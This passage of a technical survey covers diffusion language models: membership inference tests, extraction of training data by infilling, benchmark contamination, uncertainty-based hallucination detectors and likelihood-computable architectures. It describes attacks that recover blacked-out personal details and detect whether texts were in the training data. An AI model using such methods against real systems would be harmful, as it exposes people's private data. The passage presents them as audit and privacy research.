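Min-K% does no better than guessing on two of the three. The adapted version hides 15% of the tokens at a time in 16 rounds, averages the probabilities each token received, and adds up the lowest 20%. Because the masks are random, they miss about 7% of the tokens, which never get a score, and the rest are scored in whatever context the masks leave visible. A token may therefore look unlikely only because the mask hid the words that would have made it easy to predict. The lack of a reference model probably matters too, since adding one to the plain loss test raised its AUC by 0.09 to 0.19 in the ablation. The voting step added more than any other part of SAMA.

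The GitHub results need some caution. A classifier that uses only word counts identified 15.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so the member and non-member code must differ in content. Fine-tuning could then lower the loss more on members simply because they resemble one another. The same classifier was close to chance on ArXiv, so SAMA's result there is more convincing.

### JUMP: three passes instead of 32

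SAMA runs each of its two models once on each of 16 copies, for a total of 32 passes. Chen and colleagues also average their scores over four random samples, which would bring the total to 128 passes if each sample repeats the full procedure. Jun and No's test, JUMP, takes three passes and does better. It chooses which tokens to hide instead of drawing them at random.

To find the best positions, Jun and No hid the tokens of 512-token Wikipedia texts one at a time and ranked the positions by the reference model's confidence in the true token. The improvement from fine-tuning separated members from non-members most clearly at the 64 positions where the reference model was least confident. This resembles Min-K%, except that the ranking comes from the reference model. An exact ranking and comparison takes 1,024 passes per text, so JUMP uses a small add-on network to predict the reference model's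 confidence at every position in one pass. Training this network took about 27 minutes on four GPUs and required no membership labels.

JUMP then hides the 64 chosen positions together and runs each model once. It limits each of the 64 differences in log-probability to between −0.41 and +0.41, then averages them. Like SAMA's votes, this limit keeps a few extreme tokens from determining the result.

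The table shows Jun and No's averages over the six MIMIR datasets, including a control that hides 64 random positions.

| Test | Passes per text | LLaDA AUC | Dream AUC | LLaDA, found at 1% | Dream, found at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 16 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 2% | 2% |
| SAMA | 32 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 26% | 29% |
| One random mask, limited differences | 2 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 21% | 29% |
| JUMP | 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 47% | 55% |
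| JUMP without a reference model | 16 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 3% | 3% |

A single random mask performs about as well as SAMA's 16, apart from a lower detection rate on LLaDA. JUMP without the limit on each difference also falls back to 0.82 on LLaDA. Both findings suggest that handling outliers and choosing the right tokens matter more than collecting many masks. Chen and colleagues describe the weakness of diffusion models differently, emphasising the very large number of masks an attacker can try.

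Results at stricter thresholds are unreliable. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows one false positive. At that threshold, JUMP's detection rate on LLaDA's web pages has a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 53%.

Detection depends heavily on the amount of fine-tuning. After one epoch on 1,000 texts, both tests were near chance, with AUCs of 0.51 for SAMA and 0.53 for JUMP. After two, they reached 0.66 and 0.73. But the first epoch had hardly changed the model, since the loss on unseen texts had fallen by only 0.002. A single exposure can leave a detectable trace, as JUMP reached an AUC of 0.75 in another experiment, where Jun and No trained for one epoch on 6,000 texts from all six sources.

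### Using the shape of the loss curve

*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Shailesh K, 2026) uses the change in loss as more tokens are hidden to infer whether a text was in the training data. The test hides 5%, 20%, 35% and 50% of the text, with eight random masks at each level, so the fine-tuned model processes 32 masked copies. Training texts have a lower loss curve that bends more sharply. A classifier built from small decision trees uses 46 numbers per text, drawn from this curve and other measurements, including some of the model's internal states.

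On a diffusion model with 0.6 billion parameters, the classifier had a mean AUC of 0.878 over the six MIMIR datasets, against 0.816 for SAMA. Removing the loss curve lowered the AUC by 0.130, while the attention measurements added almost nothing. However, this version of SAMA used four masked copies instead of 16. In Jun and No's experiment with mixed sources, cutting SAMA from 16 copies to two lowered its AUC from 0.71 to 0.63, so the four-copy result may well understate SAMA's performance.

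The classifier also needs examples of known members and non-members. An attacker without them can fine-tune "shadow" models on other texts, where membership is known, and train the classifier on those. With three shadow models, the AUC was still 0.858. Shailesh K describes the shadow data as coming from unrelated domains, but the procedure pools texts from all six MIMIR sources, including the one under test. The attack is still realistic because the shadow texts differ from the tested ones, but the result doesn't show that it works across subjects.

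### More contexts to measure

Without a single likelihood, the older tests no longer work, but the tester has more predictions to examine. In a text of L tokens, a masked diffusion model can predict each token from 2ᴸ⁻¹ different selections of the others, instead of only from those to its left. If fine-tuning taught the model that a diagnosis early in a record goes with a drug named at the end, an auditor or an attacker can test for this by hiding the diagnosis and leaving the drug visible.

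Diffusion language models can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, which also helps in recovering training data. Tests of memorisation usually give a model the start of a training text and check whether it produces the rest. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends this test to texts masked at any positions. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) consider an attacker who has a copy of the training data with the personal details blacked out. Prompting fine-tuned diffusion models with the text on both sides of each blank recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many details as prompting them with only the text to its left.

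Diffusion models don't necessarily leak more training data than autoregressive ones. In Wang and Asokan's comparison, having diffusion models fill in blanks mostly narrowed the gap with an autoregressive model of similar size, which still leaked more. However, LLaDA leaked more email addresses than the autoregressive model when the latter always chose the most likely next token.

### What the tester needs

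Both SAMA and JUMP require a model that accepts text with masks in chosen positions and returns the probabilities of the hidden tokens. They also require the same access to a reference model, ideally the exact version from before fine-tuning. Anyone can run the tests when a developer publishes both versions, and developers can always audit their own models. Neither test can be run on a service that returns only finished text.

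An approximate reference model is a poor replacement for the base model from which fine-tuning started. When Jun and No replaced that base model, JUMP's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.70 with LLaDA-8B-Instruct and to 0.61 with a smaller distilled model.

The version of JUMP without a reference model does little better. It divides the tokens into 16 groups, hides one group at a time and compares each hidden token's log-probability with the average log-probability of a token drawn from the model's prediction. It ignores tokens with a probability of 0.99 or more, because almost any model could predict them. The score is better than chance, but it finds only 3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, which is too weak a result to establish that a particular text was in the training data.

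Neither test applies directly to DiffusionGemma, which has no masks, and Chen and colleagues did not test any diffusion models without masks. Block diffusion models have masks, but their predictions can't use later blocks, so a tester would have fewer contexts to choose from.

### Pretraining data and benchmark contamination

SAMA and JUMP detect only fine-tuning data because they measure what changed between two versions of a model. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version that can already model the language. Dream started from Qwen2.5, but Qwen2.5 is autoregressive and can't supply comparable probabilities for the same masks. There seems to be no published membership test for the pretraining data of a diffusion language model, and Shailesh K says the results may differ for pretraining.

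Experience with autoregressive models suggests that detecting whether a text was in a diffusion model's training data will be hard. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that the standard tests largely fail on pretraining data. *Gap-K%* notes that a model sees each text only a few times among an enormous number of others, so the text leaves only a weak trace. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that near-duplicates make membership itself unclear. A text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it, and a lightly edited copy may carry the same private information without counting as a member.

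Benchmark contamination ought to be easier to detect, because the tester can combine evidence from many questions. An AUC of 0.53, like JUMP's after one epoch, is barely better than chance for a single text. But if the scores are normally distributed, the averages of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would differ by about two standard errors. The hard part is finding unseen questions that are otherwise like the benchmark's. If they differ in wording or difficulty, the test may detect that difference instead, as the word-count classifier did on GitHub.

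Current methods aren't reliable on autoregressive models either. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), these methods solved 201 of 335 detection problems, or 60%. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can hide evidence of earlier training on a benchmark. Contamination also left little trace when advanced reasoning models were trained on worked solutions, which are usually unavailable for detection.

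A diffusion model would allow one check that an autoregressive model doesn't. The tester could show the model the answer to a mathematics problem and hide a number in the question, choosing one that can't be worked out from the answer. A model that often restored the exact number would probably have seen the problem before. Nobody appears to have tried this on a benchmark, and the test would need comparable unseen problems to show how often a model guesses such numbers by chance.

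## Token probabilities and the detection of hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false, or that the model's source material doesn't support. Language models tend to guess when uncertain instead of indicating their uncertainty, so measuring it can help detect hallucinations, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. A detector computes an uncertainty score for each answer and flags those whose score exceeds a threshold.

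### Confidence and agreement in autoregressive models

For an autoregressive model, the simplest score is the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model answers "It opened in 1932" and gives the first three tokens a probability of 0.95 each. The score is 0.05 if the year also has a probability of 0.95, and 0.34 if the year has a probability of 0.30.

A low probability doesn't always mean that the model lacks knowledge, because a question may have several good answers or an answer may have several good wordings. Semantic entropy removes the uncertainty about wording by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, adding up the probabilities in each group and computing the entropy over the groups. Suppose the samples are "1932", "In 1932" and "1941", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after rescaling. The entropy is 1.09 over the three strings but 0.61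 over the two meanings.

CoCoA, a newer method, multiplies the model's uncertainty about its main answer by the average dissimilarity between that answer and the sampled alternatives. With an uncertainty of 0.34 and an average dissimilarity of 0.5, the score is 0.17. Both methods have to generate several extra answers for every question, and with a diffusion model they also need a substitute for the likelihood.

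### What a "logprob" could mean for a diffusion model

Suppose someone asks a masked diffusion model who designed an obscure bridge, and it invents the two-token answer "Anna Keller". With both positions masked, the denoiser gives "Anna" a probability of 0.25 and "Keller" 0.30. The probability of "Anna" rises to 0.80 once "Keller" is visible, and that of "Keller" rises to 0.96 once "Anna" is visible. The sampler follows a confidence rule, so it reveals "Keller" first.

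| Probability of each token | Anna | Keller | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the sampler revealed it | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Given the rest of the finished text | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Averaged over random masks (geometric mean) | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The less certain token is "Keller" in the first row and "Anna" in the other two. Both unmasking orders give the answer the same probability, 0.24, and the ELBO is exact, so the difference isn't caused by an incoherent denoiser.

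The values in the first row depend on the order in which the sampler reveals the tokens. If it had revealed "Anna" first, the values would have been 0.25 for "Anna" and 0.96 for "Keller". An interface that highlighted only "Keller" as doubtful would mislead the reader, because the whole name is uncertain. Autoregressive models have the same problem, but their order is fixed.

The guess is almost undetectable in the second row, because each half of the invented name raises the probability of the other. The same double counting makes the pseudo-likelihood too high.

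The product in the first row is the probability of the path the sampler took. Some reinforcement learning methods train on this probability. If the unmasking rule is deterministic and the model never revises a token, the product is also the exact likelihood that DUEL computes. The sampler has computed every factor by the time it finishes.

Software written for autoregressive models could easily produce a fourth number by accident if it reads the denoiser's output at the last step, which has a distribution for every position. Most of the tokens are already visible in the input by then. LLaDA's training loss covers only masked positions, so that training does not make the output at a visible position a useful measure of confidence.

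### What an interface would have to return

Serving software could record each token's log-probability when the sampler reveals it, with almost no extra computation. For a model that can overwrite tokens, such as LLaDA2.1, the software would also have to specify whether the value is for the first version of the token or the last. Averages over random masks require extra passes through the model after generation. Some detectors need more than each token's log-probability, such as the entropy over the whole vocabulary or the unfinished draft at each step.

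The experiments described below all use open-weight models, so they don't show whether commercial services such as Mercury return log-probabilities, or which kind. Even if a service returned a field named "logprobs", users couldn't tell which kind it held without a description of the context in which the server computed each value.

Researchers disagree about which token-level outputs are available even when a model's weights are open. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, leave perplexity out of their tests on Dream, citing restricted access to stable token-level logits (the raw outputs that are converted into probabilities). Yet their detector uses entropies computed from Dream's predicted distributions, and another team reports perplexity for the same model.

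### Signals from the denoising path

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far. It covers eight datasets across question answering, summarisation and translation. The models are LLaDA 1.5, Dream, DiffusionGemma and ReFusion, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters.

Their Monte Carlo likelihood score is the negative of the ELBO estimate with weight L/l, computed with 16 random masks. They found that using the 128 masks recommended for LLaDA usually brought no further benefit. Their commitment score averages the negative log-probability of each token when the sampler reveals it. This score is 0.71 for "Anna Keller".

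Other scores come from the sampling process rather than the probability of the final answer. One is the number of denoiser passes, which varies because the sampler reveals more tokens per step when the model is confident. Another is the number of token flips divided by the answer's length, where a flip is a change in the most likely token at a position from one step to the next.

The last signal uses the complete drafts obtained at each step by filling every blank with its most likely token. A separate, smaller language model rates how different each draft is in meaning from the final answer, and the score is the average over all steps. If the drafts for the bridge question were "Peter Keller" and then "Anna Keller", with dissimilarities of 0.5 and 0, the score would be 0.25.

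D-CoCoA adapts CoCoA by using these drafts in place of sampled answers. It has two versions:

D-CoCoA-L = commitment score × draft dissimilarity within each block

D-CoCoA-G = Monte Carlo likelihood score per token × number of passes × draft dissimilarity over the whole answer

For "Anna Keller", treated as one block, D-CoCoA-L gives 0.71 × 0.25 = 0.18. D-CoCoA-G gives 0.71 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.36, because the two likelihood scores are equal here. DiffusionGemma has no masks, so its version of D-CoCoA-G uses the commitment score instead.

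### Results and cost

Vazhentsev and colleagues use the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well each score ranks answers. They discard the most uncertain answers first, up to half of them, and track the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 1 means the score ranks answers in the best possible order for discarding, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The table shows averages over the eight datasets. Kernel language entropy (KLE) measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, without using their probabilities.

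| Score | Extra work | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity from the last step | none | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo likelihood | 16 passes | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | – |
| Number of passes | none | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Token flips | none | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Average entropy along the path | none | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
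| Commitment score | none | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Draft dissimilarity, whole answer | text comparisons | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| D-CoCoA-L | text comparisons | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| D-CoCoA-G | passes and comparisons | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Semantic entropy, last-step probabilities | several answers | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| KLE | several answers | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
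| CoCoA with Monte Carlo likelihood | several answers and passes | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |

Last-step perplexity detects hallucinations poorly on every model, as expected, since it is computed mostly at positions where the token is already visible. The commitment score does better than the Monte Carlo likelihood on all three masked models, even though it needs no extra passes. It scores each token in the context the sampler used, while the Monte Carlo score averages over contexts that mostly did not occur during sampling.

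D-CoCoA-L is the paper's main low-compute method, but most of its performance comes from the commitment score. Comparing drafts adds only 0.02 on LLaDA 1.5 and 0.01 on ReFusion, and slightly lowers performance on DiffusionGemma, though it adds 0.08 on Dream. Average entropy along the path, which also needs no extra computation, outperforms both versions of D-CoCoA by 0.01 on ReFusion and DiffusionGemma.

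Vazhentsev and colleagues say that using the Monte Carlo likelihood consistently improves all the sampling-based methods they test, but in their tables it lowers semantic entropy's average on Dream from 0.26 to 0.15. The drop may come from converting estimated log-likelihoods back into probabilities, which semantic entropy has to do before adding them up. This conversion magnifies errors, as it does with likelihood ratios in reinforcement learning.

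Drafts can't simply replace independent samples. Using KLE to measure differences among drafts instead of sampled answers lowered its average on LLaDA 1.5 from 0.36 to −0.06. Drafts from one run depend on each other, and the early ones may be unreadable whether or not the final answer is right. Comparing each draft only with the final answer works better.

D-CoCoA-L requires far less computation than sampling. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, it added 0.2 trillion floating-point operations per answer on top of generation, compared with about 95 trillion for KLE and 153 trillion for CoCoA with the Monte Carlo likelihood. Its running-time overhead was roughly a hundredth of that of the strongest sampling methods.

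This hundredfold saving excludes the time taken to generate the original answer. If sampling took as long as ten extra generations and D-CoCoA-L took a tenth as long as one, the total time would fall from 11 generations to 1.1, a tenfold saving. Combining the two methods may be worthwhile when errors have serious consequences. On LLaDA 1.5, adding one sampled answer to D-CoCoA-L raised its average from 0.35 to 0.37, and adding two raised it to 0.38, matching the best sampling method.

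No signal works on every dataset. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, LLaDA 1.5 generates a single token in one step, so there are no earlier drafts to compare, and draft dissimilarity scores −0.05, against 0.47 for the commitment score. Generative perplexity under GPT-2 averages only 0.05 over the eight datasets, because it measures fluency and a false answer can be fluent.

### A theorem about drafts

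Vazhentsev and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for comparing drafts. They prove that, under two assumptions, the expected draft dissimilarity is at most the masked diffusion training loss.

The proof assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated, so its probabilities for the missing text match the true ones. It also assumes an ideal measure of meaning, which gives 0 if the draft and the final text mean the same and 1 otherwise. If a calibrated model gives its best draft a probability p, the draft is wrong with probability 1 − p, which is never more than −log p. The proof shows that, on average, the chance of a wrong draft is also at most the expected loss on the masked tokens. Averaging over the masking levels gives the result.

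The inequality does not need the second assumption. It holds for any measure between 0 and 1 that gives 0 to identical texts, because such a measure never exceeds the indicator of whether the texts differ. The assumption matters more in practice, because a similarity model might rate "1912" and "1921" as nearly identical, although the difference decides whether the answer is true.

Calibration is the harder assumption to accept. A model that has learned a common misconception may produce the false answer at the first step and keep it through every later step. Its draft dissimilarity is then zero, and the detector misses the error. The paper extends the theorem to miscalibrated models by adding a term for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones, but computing that term requires knowing the true distribution.

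Even with both assumptions, the theorem is too weak to support the detector. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, but the loss is summed over all tokens and exceeds 1 for any text with a probability below about 37%. "Anna Keller" has a loss of 1.43, so for realistic answers the inequality holds whatever the drafts look like. The theorem also applies to texts drawn from the data and masked at random, not to answers the model wrote along its own path. The paper acknowledges that the theorem guarantees nothing about individual answers. The case for comparing drafts therefore rests on the experiments.

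### Supervised detectors that read the path

One can also train a classifier on denoising paths with labelled answers instead of choosing a formula. TraceDet, the first prominent method of this kind, uses the entropies at each step and learns which steps are most informative. Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *DynHD* that TraceDet loses information by averaging over all tokens. When a short answer appears in a fixed-length output, padding fills many of the positions, and its entropy gives little information about factual accuracy.

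DynHD removes the padding, then records the mean entropy, the maximum entropy and the average of the highest entropies at each step. A small network, trained only on correct answers, predicts how these values normally change for a given question. The classifier uses departures from that prediction, such as uncertainty that rises again near the end, to detect hallucinations. If the padding is not removed, the AUC on TriviaQA falls from 86.6% to 74.8% for LLaDA with 128-token outputs.

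Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that in some hallucinated answers, a few tokens remain uncertain while others settle, and that an error at one token can spread to connected ones. Averaging over tokens can hide both patterns, so their method, *DeMTS*, keeps the whole grid of tokens and steps. Because the fifth token may be a name in one answer and a full stop in the next, position alone doesn't identify a token's role. DeMTS therefore learns to sort tokens into a fixed set of groups by uncertainty, meaning and position, and follows the groups over time. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier detectors on two models and three benchmarks.

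The metric in *TRE* needs no training. It sums the entropies of tokens at the steps when the sampler reveals them, giving later steps more weight. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, it detects hallucinations with an AUC of 82.2%, compared with 53.9% when using tokens that were already visible and 63.9% when using those still masked. The gap is smaller on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts. Already visible tokens give 84.0% there, and newly revealed tokens give 85.6%. The extra weight on later steps adds at most about one percentage point on the three datasets, so most of the metric's performance comes from the choice of tokens.

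The table compares these methods in two sets of experiments. The AUCs come from the DynHD and TRE papers and are averages over three question-answering datasets at two settings. The rejection ratios come from Vazhentsev and colleagues, who retrained TraceDet and DynHD on up to 1,000 labelled examples from each of eight datasets.

| Detector | AUC, LLaDA | AUC, Dream | Ratio, LLaDA 1.5 | Ratio, Dream | Ratio, ReFusion | Ratio, DiffusionGemma |
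|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | 72.0% | 80.8% | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| DynHD | 84.2% | 84.3% | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| TRE, untrained | 82.7% | 81.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Commitment score, untrained | – | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

DynHD's advertised lead of 12.2 points over TraceDet is on LLaDA, and the lead falls to 3.5 points on Dream. In the independent comparison, TraceDet does better on two of the four models. The evaluations differ in tasks, metrics and decoding. Vazhentsev and colleagues used parallel decoding for the masked models, which produces shorter paths and may leave less for a classifier to learn from.

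Qian and colleagues test on only 300 answers per dataset, so chance could also affect the results. If half of those answers were hallucinations, an AUC of 85% would have a 95% confidence interval of about four points either way. The labels come from GPT-4o mini, which agreed with human judges 94% of the time.

A supervised detector also has to work on questions unlike its training data. When Qian and colleagues trained DynHD on one dataset and tested it on another, its average AUC was 72.9%, higher than TraceDet's 66.3% but well below DynHD's results when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. An untrained score is easier to justify for unfamiliar questions, especially as supervised path detectors show no consistent advantage over the commitment score in the broader comparison. Classifiers that use other internal signals may be more promising. TAD, a supervised detector that uses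 attention weights and was designed for autoregressive models, averaged 0.43 on both ReFusion and DiffusionGemma, although its DiffusionGemma average omits MMLU.

A sampler that acts on uncertainty could also change what these detectors measure. *Optimizing Decoding Paths in Masked Diffusion Models by Quantifying Uncertainty* (2025) uses path-level entropy to steer generation towards less uncertain paths. If the sampler has already avoided high entropy, the remaining errors may be those with low entropy, which an entropy score is least able to detect.

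### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

The AUC and the rejection ratio depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would change neither. That order is enough to choose the riskiest tenth of answers for human review, but not to tell whether a particular answer has a 5% or a 40% chance of being wrong.

The second person needs a calibrated detector: of the answers to which it assigns a 20% risk of error, about 20% should be wrong. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated risk and the actual error rate. On LLaDA 1.5, kernel language entropy ranks answers slightly better than the commitment score (0.36 against 0.33), but its calibration error in the same study is much higher (0.26 against 0.14).

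However, these calibration figures depend on an arbitrary conversion. Vazhentsev and colleagues rescale the scores on each dataset so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Suppose three answers have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which become 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a fourth answer with a score of 2.1 changes the first three to 0, 0.05 and 0.1. A low calibration error under this conversion may therefore reflect the distribution of scores in one test set as much as how well the detector estimates risk.

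A better approach is to fit a curve from score to error rate on one set of labelled answers and test it on another. The curve needs rechecking whenever the task or the unmasking rule changes, because both affect the scores. The same applies to an exact probability, such as that of a multiple-choice letter, which can also be poorly calibrated.

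## Architectures that restore a computable likelihood

Most of the substitutes in earlier sections leave the diffusion model unchanged and estimate the likelihood it can't compute. DUEL computes an exact value, but only for samplers with a deterministic unmasking rule. A developer can also change the network so that scoring a text takes less computation.

### Why bidirectional attention needs a pass for every state

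A transformer computes each position's vector from the vectors of the positions it attends to. In an ordinary denoiser, every position attends to every other, including the blanks, so revealing one token can change the vectors at every position. Sahoo and colleagues explain that this rules out exact key–value caching, which lets an autoregressive model store its results for earlier tokens and reuse them at every step.

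Scoring has the same problem. To score "AB" from left to right, the denoiser must give the probability of A with no tokens visible and the probability of B with A visible. The first requires A to be masked, since otherwise the denoiser could copy it from the input, and the second requires A to be unmasked. The two probabilities therefore need separate passes, and scoring 1,024 tokens in a single order takes 1,024 passes.

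### Scoring a whole order in one pass

Sahoo and colleagues' Eso-LM uses causal attention on shuffled text. Tokens enter the network in the order they are unmasked, each labelled with its original position. Each token attends only to itself and to tokens earlier in that order, so revealing more tokens never changes the vectors of those already processed. To train the model, Sahoo and colleagues mask random tokens, move the visible ones to the front in random order and apply an ordinary causal attention mask.

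To score a text, these models join a clean copy and a fully masked copy, both shuffled into the same order. Each mask attends to itself and to the clean tokens that come before it in that order. If "AB" is scored from right to left, the mask for B attends to no clean tokens and gives B a probability of 0.2. The mask for A attends to the clean B and gives A a probability of 0.7. The likelihood of "AB" in this order is the product, 0.14. Computing it takes one pass over four positions, or 2L positions for a text of L tokens.

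Averaging the log-probability over random orders gives an estimate of the ELBO that is much less noisy than one from random masks. Sahoo and colleagues estimated the ELBO 100 times for one web text. The standard deviation was 0.56 nats per token with ten random masks per estimate and 0.03 with a single random order.

Reinforcement learning may benefit most, because the sampler has already chosen the order, so there is no need to average over orders. One pass can give the exact probability of the sampled path, while an ordinary denoiser takes about 256 passes for a typical answer. Kuleshov and colleagues describe an exact one-pass estimator for models that support any-order decoding. For other models, they describe an approximate version that trades accuracy against computation.

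Causal attention also makes Eso-LM's predictions depend on the order in which the visible tokens appeared, not only on which tokens are visible. Running the network once per set of visible tokens is therefore not enough, and computing an exact sum for eight tokens would require scoring all 40,320 orders.

### How close the estimate gets to the exact likelihood

For longer texts, Sahoo and colleagues use the multi-sample ELBO, which approaches the exact log-likelihood as the number of sampled orders, K, grows. The table shows perplexities for Eso-LM and MDLM, a standard masked diffusion model of similar size, on LM1B (128-token texts) and OpenWebText (1,024-token texts).

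| Orders sampled (K) | Eso-LM, LM1B | MDLM, LM1B | Eso-LM, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.53 | 31.19 | 31.71 |
| 10 | 34.49 | 28.66 | 30.50 |
| 100 | 33.00 | 27.57 | 29.80 |
| 1,000 | 32.09 | 26.82 | 29.31 |
| 5,000 | 31.65 | – | – |

The last value in each column, which Sahoo and colleagues call exact, is an upper bound on perplexity that is still falling as orders are added. On OpenWebText, the true value could be a good deal lower. A standard deviation of 0.03 nats per token is about 31 nats over 1,024 tokens. If the text's log-probabilities under different orders were normally distributed with that spread, the best of 1,000 orders would typically give it a probability a few thousand times higher than the next best. The average would then depend almost entirely on one order, and better ones could easily be missing from the sample. This may also be why extra orders lower the perplexity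 less on OpenWebText than on LM1B.

MDLM can use the same formula, but at K = 1,000 it needs 128,000 passes for each LM1B text, whereas Eso-LM needs 1,000.

The values for K = 1 should match the ordinary ELBO, but the usual masked-token calculation gives Eso-LM lower perplexities of 36.12 on LM1B and 30.06 on OpenWebText. This is probably because the usual calculation lets a masked token also attend to earlier masked tokens, as in training. The one-pass calculation hides those earlier masked tokens, which matches a sampler that reveals one token at a time.

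### What Eso-LM gives up

At K = 1,000, Eso-LM's perplexity on LM1B is 5.3 points higher than MDLM's because its visible tokens cannot attend to one another in both directions. When Sahoo and colleagues removed this restriction in an ablation, the ELBO perplexity fell from 36.12 to 30.96, slightly below MDLM's 31.78. But the restriction also makes the likelihood computable. Without it, each newly revealed token changes the vectors of all the visible ones, so the model can no longer use caching during diffusion or score an order in one pass.

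Eso-LM can recover the loss by generating less of the text through diffusion. Its hybrid form generates a random share of the tokens by diffusion, then fills in the rest from left to right. With 5,000 orders, its LM1B perplexity is 28.07 when it generates half the tokens by diffusion, 24.80 for a quarter and 23.02 for an eighth. The purely autoregressive version has an exact perplexity of 21.86.

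Caching makes Eso-LM much faster than MDLM. Eso-LM took 82 seconds to generate 8,192 tokens one at a time, compared with 5,438 seconds for MDLM, 268 for a block diffusion model with blocks of 16, and 54 for the autoregressive model. The next table compares sample quality on OpenWebText, using MAUVE and generative perplexity under GPT-2 Large. Times are for a batch of 512 texts.

| Model | Passes | Seconds | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
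|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 16 | 13.8 | 109.7 | 0.14 |
| MDLM | 64 | 53.5 | 51.1 | 0.61 |
| MDLM | 657 | 566.2 | 37.2 | 0.73 |
| Eso-LM, all diffusion | 64 | 4.4 | 61.4 | 0.42 |
| Eso-LM, all diffusion | 251 | 10.5 | 50.8 | 0.48 |
| Eso-LM, all diffusion | 906 | 33.3 | 48.9 | 0.54 |
| Eso-LM, one sixteenth diffusion | 1,010 | 37.3 | 25.5 | 0.83 |

MDLM writes better text than Eso-LM with the same number of passes. Sahoo and colleagues argue that time is the fairer comparison, and say that Eso-LM trained only for diffusion produces better text at every time budget. Their figures support this up to about 40 seconds per batch, but from 53 seconds MDLM is ahead on MAUVE if Eso-LM also generates everything by diffusion. The model in the last row, trained with a quarter of the tokens written by diffusion, has by far the best quality, but it takes 1,010 passes to write 1,024 tokens, so it hardly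 generates in parallel.

### Confining the sum to blocks

Block diffusion allows bidirectional attention only within a block, so each block has its own, smaller sum over orders. Developers adopted the design mainly because it can generate texts of variable length, whereas plain masked diffusion generates texts of a fixed length, and because the network can cache each finished block. Kuleshov and colleagues describe blocks as the mainstream way to produce variable-length texts.

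The feasibility of computing the exact likelihood depends on the block size. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the exact sums take 3,840 block evaluations with blocks of four and about 4.2 million with blocks of 16, the size used in the Nemotron diffusion models. LLaDA's blocks of 32 would need about 1.4 × 10¹¹. Kuleshov and colleagues say that developers often choose the block size to make the best use of the graphics processor, so blocks may be far too large for an exact sum.

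Small blocks also limit parallel generation, because tokens revealed together are close neighbours and can easily conflict. Sahoo and colleagues found that a model with blocks of 16 tokens had a generative perplexity of 240 and a MAUVE of 0.01 at 316 passes per text, compared with 40 and 0.69 for MDLM at 251 passes. At 984 passes, the block model reached 38 and 0.72. They also found that the public code for these models defaults to 5,000 steps per block, so it almost always reveals one token at a time, and that it retries each sample up to ten times until one passes a quality check.

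### Checking a perplexity of 22.36

*Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (Karami and Ghodsi, 2026) presents ARMD, another network that scores a whole order in one pass. ARMD keeps two vectors for each position in the first half of its layers, instead of adding a masked copy of the text. One vector includes the token at that position and provides context for later predictions, while the other excludes the token and is used to predict it. Each training step takes about 1.22 times as long as for a standard autoregressive model.

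ARMD has a test perplexity of 22.36 on LM1B, against 22.83 for an autoregressive transformer and 31.78 for MDLM. These numbers are not directly comparable. The autoregressive value comes from an exact left-to-right likelihood, while MDLM's comes from the ordinary ELBO. Using the multi-sample ELBO lowers MDLM's perplexity to 26.82. Karami and Ghodsi don't state which token order they used to compute ARMD's 22.36, or whether it is a bound.

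The training procedure suggests that 22.36 is for left-to-right order or something close to it. ARMD was trained only on left-to-right order for the first 100,000 of its one million steps. The number of shuffled tokens then rose gradually to a maximum of 8 out of 128. A model trained this way has had little training on fully random orders and would probably score much worse on them. If 22.36 is a left-to-right value, it is exact, and it suggests that a little shuffling does not harm an autoregressive model, but it would not show that diffusion in a free order performs as well as autoregression.

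Differences in the data could also explain the 0.47-point lead over the autoregressive baseline. Karami and Ghodsi pad or truncate each text to 128 tokens, while the baseline figures appear to come from packed data, where sentences are joined to fill the 128 tokens. Sahoo and colleagues say that packing raises a model's perplexity.

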